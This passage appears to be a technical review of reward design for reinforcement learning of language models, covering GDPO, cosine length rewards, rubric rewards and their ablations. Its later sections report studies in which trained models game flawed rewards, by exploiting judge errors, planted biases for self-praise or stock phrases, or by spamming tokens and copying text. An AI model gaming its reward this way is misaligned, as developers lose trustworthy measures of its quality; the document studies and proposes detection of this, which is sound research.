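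However, GDPO magnifies differences that are rare within a group, so a format term with a lower weight than correctness can still outweigh it. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and only one rollout, which is among the correct ones, uses the wrong layout. With a correctness weight of 1 and a format weight of 0.8, that rollout scores 1 − 0.8 × 2.65 = −1.12, while a wrong answer in the right layout scores −1 + 0.8 × 0.38 = −0.70. A plain sum would rank the correct answer higher, by 1 to 0.8, but GDPO ranks it lower. The order reverses at any format weight above 0.66 in this example, and above 0.48 in a group of 16 with the same pattern.

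### Results for GDPO

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on ToolRL's reward, which combines a format term with partial credit for tool calls. They trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models five times with each method and averaged the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
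| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO leads in accuracy by 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger. The repeated runs make the lead more credible than most comparisons of rewards. But the correctness score has six times the range of the format score, so normalizing them separately also gives format more weight. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would show how much of the gain comes from the added weight.

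The zero in the third row suggests that simply removing the division is risky. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. Weight cancellation may also have helped ordinary GRPO here. When four attempts at a tool call are equally wrong, dividing by the standard deviation turns a one-point difference in format reward into a full-sized update. Without the division, the format term stays small relative to the correctness term.

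On math problems, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. The averages below cover five benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO | AIME: untrained / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 51.7 / 51.8 / 55.0 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4 |
| Qwen3-Instruct, 4B | 71.8 / 70.6 / 70.9 | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9 |
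| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 68.0 / 68.3 / 68.9 | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1 |

GDPO outperformed GRPO by 3.2 points on the smallest model and by less than one point on the other two. GRPO's correctness reward on the smallest model began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps, so part of the gap may come from one run that deteriorated late in training. Neither method raised AIME accuracy above its starting point, but both made responses much shorter. On AIME, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and to 0.2% with GDPO.

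Hu and colleagues later compared GRPO and GDPO on programming, using a seven-term reward. The reward gives 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for resembling a reference program's structure, 0.25 for running without errors, up to 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and successful compilation. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models of four sizes and measured average accuracy across four benchmarks.

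| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO and GRPO were nearly equal up to 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, the smallest models benefited most from GDPO. Together, the two papers don't suggest that GDPO's benefit depends consistently on model size.

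CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' own method, keeps the plain sum in the numerator but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, so a term with a large range no longer dominates the scaling. This also prevents weight cancellation, though they don't describe it that way. When only one term varies, the denominator is 1, so a format term worth 0.05 produces advantages no larger than 0.05. Preventing weight cancellation may account for part of the gain.

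On the 228 test problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, GRPO training raised the share of the smallest model's programs that ran without errors from 61.4% to 87.7%, but the number that passed every test rose only from four to seven. Hu and colleagues report no run that rewarded only passing the tests, so their results don't show whether the other six reward terms helped or hindered.

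### A reward that depends on length

Some composite rewards are designed to fix a training problem that an answer check doesn't fix. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from a larger model. They then trained both models using PPO, with a reward of one point per correct answer. The responses grew until many hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens before reaching an answer, and training accuracy dropped, at times to almost zero. JustRL's models didn't have this problem under a binary reward, so it depends on the model and the training setup.

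Yeo and colleagues' remedy makes the reward depend on both correctness and length. For a response of length L, with a maximum of L_max, it is

R = r_L + ½(r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

where r_0 is the reward at zero length and r_L the reward at full length. (The paper's printed formula, with its arguments in the order given, would swap the two ends. This version follows the paper's definitions.) In the main experiments, a correct answer earns 2 when very short and falls smoothly to 1 near the limit. A wrong answer earns −10 when very short and rises to 0 near the limit, and a response that hits the limit gets −10. A correct answer always beats a wrong one. Among correct answers the reward favors brevity, and among wrong answers it favors longer attempts, on the theory that a policy that is failing should think for longer.

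This cosine reward stabilized response length and accuracy in training, and accuracy on other benchmarks improved. But with enough training, the policy began to lengthen its responses to hard problems by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They added a penalty of 0.05 for each token in any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response, which improved accuracy and shortened the responses.

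They also found that PPO worked better when each term had its own discount factor than when the two were combined in a single sum. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away counts for almost nothing. This suits a repetition penalty, because the tokens responsible for the repetition are nearby. The same factor works very badly for correctness, because early reasoning then gets almost no credit for the final answer.

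| Discount for correctness | Discount for repetition | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no reinforcement learning | | 50.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% |

All four trained models use the same reward terms, but their accuracy varies by ten points depending on how PPO assigns credit for them. GRPO with outcome rewards can't distinguish between these ways of assigning credit because it has a single advantage per rollout.

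Yeo and colleagues also reversed the preference among correct answers, so that longer ones earned more. Answer length grew very rapidly, and accuracy on other tasks fell somewhat because the model often failed to finish within the limit.

### Is less more?

A bachelor's thesis from the University of Groningen seems to offer a direct test of simple against composite rewards. Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K problems, using groups of six and five random seeds for each of three rewards:

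- Default = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format
- Cosine-penalty = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.05 × format + 0.1 × cosine + 0.05 × repetition
- Complete = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.05 × format + 0.1 × cosine + 0.05 × repetition + 0.1 × reasoning

The repetition term is the share of three-word sequences that are unique, and the reasoning term counts markers such as "Step 1:", up to three. All three designs give zero to a response without the required tags.

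The default reward reached 48.4% accuracy on the GSM8K test, the cosine-penalty reward 22.8% and the complete reward 29.9%. Pradipta concludes that "less is more" in reward design, but the experiment doesn't fully support this. Although the five seeds make it unlikely that the default reward's lead is luck, the complete reward, with five terms, did better than the cosine-penalty reward, with four, so accuracy didn't simply fall as terms were added.

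The more likely cause is the cosine term, which differs from the one it was modeled on. The thesis gives the reward as 0.8 + ½(1 − cos πp) for a correct answer and −0.1 − ⅖(1 + cos πp) for a wrong one, where p is the response's length divided by a cap of 500.

| Length as a share of the cap | Yeo and colleagues, correct | Yeo and colleagues, wrong | Pradipta, correct | Pradipta, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
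| Near 0 | 2 | −10 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Half | 1.5 | −5 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Just under 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

Pradipta's version rewards length whether or not the answer is right, so it favors longer answers among the correct ones. The same preference made length explode in Yeo and colleagues' experiment. Pradipta's version also has no penalty for exceeding the cap.

The small weight of 0.1 cancels out of the advantage whenever all six answers are right or all six are wrong. Suppose all six are correct, five are 250 tokens long and one is 500. If their repetition scores are equal, the longest earns 0.05 more than the others and gets an advantage of +2.24, the same as the only correct answer in a group of six gets under the default reward.

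The training results fit this explanation. Responses averaged 287 tokens with the default reward, 412 with the cosine-penalty reward and 385 with the complete one. Three of the five cosine-penalty runs collapsed, and Pradipta found that the models had learned to write long text with little content. The 22.8% average includes these collapsed runs. If they scored close to zero, the other two averaged about 57%, which would be better than the default reward. The learning rate was also 100 times what Yeo and colleagues used for their policy, which may have made training less stable with every reward design.

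Even the best score is low compared with the 53.75% that Palandye and colleagues reached on the same test with an answer-only reward and a Qwen2.5 model a third of the size. Pradipta writes that the cosine-penalty reward "barely improved" on the untrained model, which implies a starting score near 20%. A base model can score that low because it doesn't use the required tags, so some of the default reward's gain may have come from learning the format. Pradipta also reports that 64.9% of the default model's responses used step markers, though the reward didn't include them. Without the untrained model's rate, this doesn't show that training caused the model to use them.

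*Simpler is Better* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2025), a student project at the University of Michigan, supports the same conclusion using the original shape of the cosine reward. The students trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. They compared basic format and correctness rewards with a cosine reward plus repetition penalty, and with a version that adjusted the weights during training. Both of the more elaborate rewards shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy. The slides don't give the size of the drop in accuracy, and the project covered only one model and one dataset. Repetition was rare under every reward, and the school problems fitted within a limit of 1,024 tokens. The cosine reward was designed to fix runaway length, but there was little of it here, so the reward mainly pushed the model towards shorter reasoning.

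### Requiring correctness first

Developers can also combine terms so that a secondary one counts only when the answer is right. Liu and colleagues tried this after finding that weights alone gave them little control. When they lowered the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses barely changed. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Weight cancellation could explain this for GRPO, but GDPO, which applies its weights after normalizing, was almost as insensitive. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that writing less is much easier than solving more problems, so the policy learns to write less first at almost any weight.

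They then gave the length point only to correct responses. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. At the start, its average accuracy was 68.0%, and 85.6% of its AIME responses exceeded the limit.

| Method | Length point for | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Any short response | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Short, correct responses | 68.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
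| GDPO | Any short response | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Short, correct responses | 70.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, to above the untrained model's 55.4%. More responses also ran long, as expected if the policy is no longer rewarded for short wrong answers. Changing the weight now also had a steadier effect.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) achieves something similar by multiplying the task reward by a length score instead of adding the two. It proves that an added length term affects the advantages even when every attempt earns the same task reward, whereas multiplication makes length matter more as the task reward rises. If every attempt fails and earns 0, all the products are 0 and length has no effect.

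Neither method removes weight cancellation from groups in which every answer is right. Only length varies in these groups, so it again determines the whole update. This does less damage than in groups where every answer is wrong, because the update only favors some correct answers over others, but it can still penalize a long, careful solution as heavily as an error.

Adding length or style terms only when the answer is correct prevents them from compensating for a wrong one. The same condition would defeat the purpose of partial credit, which is meant to lead the policy towards its first correct answer.

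### Making a very low score count for more

With graded scores, a plain sum lets a very good score on one quality make up for a dangerous score on another. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a remedy from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one. They transform a score before adding it, so that gains above a threshold count for less and less while losses below it count for more. With the settings they chose, a score r becomes

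ln(1 + r) if r is above 0, and 2r otherwise

A response that scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness has the same total, 2, as a response that scores 1 for each. If the harmlessness scores are first transformed, so that −2 becomes −4 and 1 becomes ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the totals are 0 and 1.69, and the safer response scores higher.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with two reward models and applied the transformation only to the harmlessness reward. A larger model then compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. It rated the two responses equally harmless in 55% of pairs and the transformed-reward model's response more harmless in 75% of the rest, or about a third of all pairs. Helpfulness was almost unchanged, with the transformed-reward model winning 52% of the pairs that weren't ties. The model trained on the plain sum had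 learned to answer harmless questions with disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" and with smiley faces, apparently because these raised its scores from the two reward models.

| Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Harmlessness preference | Helpfulness preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | Doubled | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Unchanged | Doubled | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Logarithm | Unchanged | 0.57 | 0.27 |

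A preference of 0.5, counting ties as half, means parity with the plain sum. Doubling the low scores without the logarithm gave most of the benefit and made the model more helpful. The logarithm without the doubling made the model evasive, which is odd, because smaller gains from harmlessness should have weakened the incentive to dodge questions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues didn't compare the transformation with a plain sum that gave harmlessness more weight, so the improvement may come more from the extra emphasis on safety than from the shape of the curve.

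The transformation can't help with a term that is always 0 or 1, such as an answer check. Any function of a two-valued score also has just two values, so transforming the score only changes the term's weight.

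## Rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer, and how models exploit detailed rewards

A program can't grade medical advice, creative writing or instruction following by comparing a response with a single correct answer. Good medical advice can be phrased in many ways, and advice that gives the correct dose can still be dangerous if it leaves out a warning. Two good stories on the same theme may not share a sentence. Instructions often mix requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, with others that it can't, such as a friendly tone.

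Rubric rewards are meant for tasks without a checkable answer. A judge marks each response against written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary answer check is a rubric with a single criterion.

### Building a rubric reward

One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is also risky. The table uses four of the rubric's seven criteria. Suppose response A recommends 150 mEq and adds nothing else. Response B recommends the full 780 mEq, but describes the acidosis as severe and explains that doctors often give a partial dose to avoid overcorrection.

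| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why a partial dose is safer | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| If it gives the full dose, mentions the risks | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

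r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. Both responses earn 1.9 / 2.9 ≈ 0.66, so GRPO would give them the same advantage, although B recommends about five times the reference dose. The instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission makes the response invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce that.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then mark B down heavily for its dose, but developers can no longer see how much each criterion counted.

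Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, keep the separate verdicts but change how they are weighted. They use a statistical model from exam design that treats each verdict as evidence of a response's underlying quality. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the better responses in the current group from the worse ones, whereas fixed points stay the same even when every response meets the criterion. They report gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO on the harder criteria in medicine and science.

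People can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. For larger training sets, Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write the criteria from reference answers. They requested 7 to 20 per question and got an average of 7.5.

### Do rubrics improve on a judge's overall rating?

Gunjal and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers. Compared with training on the judge's direct 1-to-10 rating, the best rubric method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Training on four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, worked less well than training on criteria written for each question.

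A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
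| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed rating with a reference, but the difference was 0.3 points. The weakest method did not use a reference answer, which makes it useful where none exists.

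HealthBench itself scores responses with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation. A policy that had learned what this judge scores highly could therefore do well on the test too. GPQA avoids this problem because its questions have known answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

The best-known study of instruction following is *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues. They had models write responses of varying quality to each of 130,000 real user requests. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways a response could fail and turned them into yes-or-no questions with importance weights.

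The same large model judged two new responses to each request, scoring them from 0 to 100 on every question, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Direct Preference Optimization to prefer the higher-scoring response. The table compares this method with the same training based on two learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, or on the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

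| Source of preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | **55.1** | **44.8** |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | **72.6** | **84.1** | **75.3** | 54.6 | 36.2 |

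The first three benchmarks test whether a model meets explicit requirements, and the other two test general helpfulness. The checklist improved all five scores, though it barely raised the strict IFEval score. Skywork did better than the checklist on general helpfulness, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title overstates its results.

The fairest test of the checklist is against the judge alone, because both used the same large model. The checklist did better on every benchmark. In one example, the judge alone gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the mixture 0. Programs explain at most part of the advantage, because the checklist without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, compared with 70.3 for the judge alone.

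### Earlier work on detailed feedback

Before rubrics became common, Wu, Hu and colleagues asked people to mark specific errors in long answers (*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, 2023). They trained separate reward models for irrelevant phrases, false sentences and missing information, then used them to train T5-large, an older language model, with PPO. In 200 comparisons, human judges preferred this model's answers 30.5% of the time and those of a model given ordinary preference training 24.5% of the time, with the rest tied. That difference could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that the separate reward models led to fewer false statements and more complete answers.

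Specific questions were also easier to learn from. The reward model for completeness predicted 70.9% of human comparisons correctly, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model.

In another experiment, Wu, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. One reward scored the complete text, and the other scored each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. As in potential-based shaping, the sentence scores add up to the score for the whole text, apart from a constant. The two rewards therefore differed mainly in when they arrived, which makes this an unusually clean test of giving credit earlier. Averaged over three runs, toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores.

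Yang and colleagues note that developers have also used detailed criteria, in the form of rule-based rewards, to encode desirable behavior in safety-critical settings. In 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI described a good refusal in short statements, for example that it contains an apology and doesn't judge the user. A language model assessed each statement, and the researchers added the combined result to the score from a helpfulness reward model.

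### How many criteria, and how specific?

In one of Gunjal and colleagues' ablations, full rubrics scored 37.2% on HealthBench and rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. The extra criteria seem to have helped, but the weights did not, since removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%. The earlier table gives 35.9% for what appears to be the same full-rubric setup, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

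Longer lists of criteria can also be repetitive. *ARCO* (2026) tested between one and nine criteria per step on an agent that answers questions in several steps. Accuracy peaked at 42.8% with three criteria, fell with five and seven, and partly recovered with nine. The nine criteria covered only about three distinct themes. In a weighted sum, the reward counts a theme three times if three criteria cover it.

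*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rubrics from different sources averaged about 9 to 24 requirements each. Repeatedly rewriting the rubrics did not steadily improve training, and one set of fairly broad, hard-to-verify criteria gave the best results on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Broad criteria can leave the policy more freedom in how it reasons, much as an outcome reward does.

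How specific a rubric should be may also depend on the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that smaller judges may need more precise criteria than larger ones. Gunjal and colleagues' results fit this only loosely:

| Judge used in training | Rubric | Overall rating only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
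| Qwen, 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |

The smallest judge benefited most from the rubric, but the benefit didn't shrink steadily with size.

### Closing one loophole and opening another

An extra criterion can stop a policy from exploiting the others. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and suit its context.

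Wu, Hu and colleagues saw the reverse when they removed a reward. Without the relevance reward, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 and the completeness score nearly tripled, as the model copied long passages from its source documents. Without the factuality reward, the model gave direct answers that were often made up. Each reward had limited how much the policy could gain from the others.

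But every added term gives the policy another way to earn points. In *ATLAS*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to use five special tokens. Each token stands for a visual operation, such as drawing a line or marking a region, but nothing is drawn. The reward combined correctness, format and use of the special tokens, with penalties for long responses and too many special tokens. The table shows average accuracy on BLINK, a visual reasoning benchmark.

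| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five terms | 51.3% |
| Without the format reward | 50.0% |
| Without the length penalty | 49.2% |
| Without the penalty for too many special tokens | 47.0% |

Without the last penalty, the model produced up to 18.7 special tokens per response, compared with an average of 4.8 in the examples Guo and colleagues describe. They conclude that the model was collecting the reward for using the tokens.

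That explanation doesn't match the reward they define. A response earns the usage reward if its answer is correct and it contains at least one special token, so further special tokens add nothing. The program may have computed the reward differently. Or the training algorithm may have caused the repetition, because it adds an extra update on the special tokens alone, which makes them more likely whenever a response has a positive advantage. Guo and colleagues report no run without the usage reward, so it's unclear whether the model needed both the reward and the penalty that restrained it.

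### Measuring exploitation of rubrics

With a rubric, a policy can exploit either the judge's mistakes or gaps in the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, changing only the judge between runs in each field. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model. A panel of three newer models from different companies then graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

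Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had just begun to earn credit for and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise with the weak judge could happen without any new exploitation, because the judge's errors make up a larger share of new credit as the policy runs out of criteria it can genuinely learn to meet. HealthBench scores are better evidence of harm. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other policy kept improving to 0.316.

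The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. In about a third of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. On the bicarbonate question, this would mean accepting "150 mEq" from a response that never mentions the four-hour period. In other cases, the judge inferred a statement that the response didn't make, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar error called vacuous credit, in which a judge rewards empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

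Splitting compound criteria would make the first kind of error less likely but would lengthen the rubric. It wouldn't solve the other problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges with a rubric preferred its responses, while judges without one preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the required points, but its factual accuracy, conciseness and relevance had declined. Most of its gains came on criteria that reward a response for mentioning something. A response can meet more of these criteria by making more claims, and the rubric may not penalize false claims that its writer didn't anticipate.

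The preference of judges without a rubric for the original responses shows that two reasonable ways of measuring quality can lead to different conclusions about whether training helped. It doesn't prove that the original responses were better, because these judges have biases too. The disagreement also weakens the evidence from HealthBench, which scores responses on coverage of written criteria in much the same way.

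### Planting a known flaw in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added a known bias to an ordinary rubric judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The judge added 0.5 to a response's normal score if the response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout, a blessing or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on medical questions, using one bias per run.

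The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the results on medical questions, as HealthBench scores.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| Judge without an added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The self-praise bonus left the model worse than before training. The bonuses for words and blessings canceled most of the gain from training. On instruction following, all three biases the model successfully exploited left it below its starting score.

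Policies took between 68 and 478 training steps to discover a bias. In instruction following, the policy began to exploit the bonus for words at about step 116, the bonus for layout at 301 and the bonus for self-praise at 478. The bonuses found sooner were for features that had appeared more often in successful responses at the start of training. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the ordinary reward had already been making those features more common. A policy can therefore begin to exploit a flaw without searching for it, if the flaw favors something that good responses also contain.

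Developers can watch for exploitation by having a stronger judge from another model family grade some responses during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in the training judge would only shift its scores by a fixed amount, so it couldn't explain why those scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those responses without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric describes. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or began to grow midway through training. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's scores kept rising until almost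 the end.

Other methods are meant to prevent exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each step, so the policy can't keep optimizing against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

### Do more capable models exploit rewards more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulated environments with flawed reward functions. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the intended task. In some cases, behavior shifted sharply once the agent passed a certain level of capability.

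Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained language models on scores from smaller reward models that imitated it. As training continued, the smaller model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores peaked and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. When the imitating model was larger, the large model's scores improved more before they fell. Of the two sizes of language model compared, the larger gained less from training but didn't overoptimize more.

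Recent rubric experiments are closer to the second result. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with the weak judge on models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, as at 7 billion, the judge was wrong about roughly 39% of the criteria it newly credited at the start, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Changing the judge made a far larger difference than making the policy more than four times as big. But all three policies came from one model family, and the researchers tested only the weak judge at the larger sizes. A weak judge's errors may be so easy to exploit that a 7-billion-parameter model already exploits most of them.

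Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment suggests how capability could still matter. When they directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature that earned a bonus, it produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. The layout was also the only bias that the policy exploited slowly after discovering it. A more capable model could probably produce the layout more reliably and so exploit that bonus faster, but they trained only one size of model and so could not test this prediction.

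A flaw that takes skill to exploit might therefore go unnoticed in small models and cause trouble only in larger ones, while a flaw that rewards a few stock phrases would affect both. Mahmoud and colleagues' results mainly concern flaws that are easy to exploit, since giving half of a two-part answer takes no special skill. Testing the harder ones would require training models of several sizes against the same planted flaws, including some that the smallest model can rarely exploit even when asked to.
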